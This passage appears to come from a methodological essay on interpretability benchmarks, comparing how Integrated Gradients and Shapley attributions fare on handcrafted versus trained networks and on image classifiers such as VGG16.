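*InterpBench* describes its networks as a worst case, arguing that techniques that fail on them will also fail on leading language models. Zhang and colleagues argue more cautiously that a method that fails in a controlled setting can be unreliable elsewhere. A failure on one network refutes the claim that a method is faithful to every network of that kind, but it does not show how the method will perform on another. In *XAI-Units*, IG's error on the cancelling switch was 0.175 on the handcrafted networks and 0.060 on the trained ones. Success on one network does not show this either, since on the switch that changes a weight, IG's error rose from zero on the handcrafted networks to 0.084 on the trained ones.

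The Shapley errors hardly differed between handcrafted and trained networks, and I think the measure explains why. The switches are always 0 or 1 in the data. The Shapley value uses only outputs with the switch fully on or off, and training largely determines those outputs. IG uses gradients at points where the switch is partly on, and two networks that agree on all the data can behave very differently there. Results from handcrafted networks should therefore carry over better to trained ones for methods that put their weight on realistic inputs. The evidence is thin, because it comes from two small tasks whose trained networks were imperfect.

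Even a planted pattern does not establish what a trained image network uses. When Lee and colleagues trained networks to recognise shapes on varied backgrounds, IG put about 95% of its attribution inside the shape for a convolutional network and about 68% for a vision transformer. The transformer may have relied more on the background, or IG may have described the transformer's behaviour less accurately. Zhang and colleagues had the same problem when they applied IG to VGG16, a standard photograph classifier. Changing the baseline changed which objects IG highlighted, but nobody knows which pixels VGG16 relies on, so they could not tell which baseline gave the better explanation.
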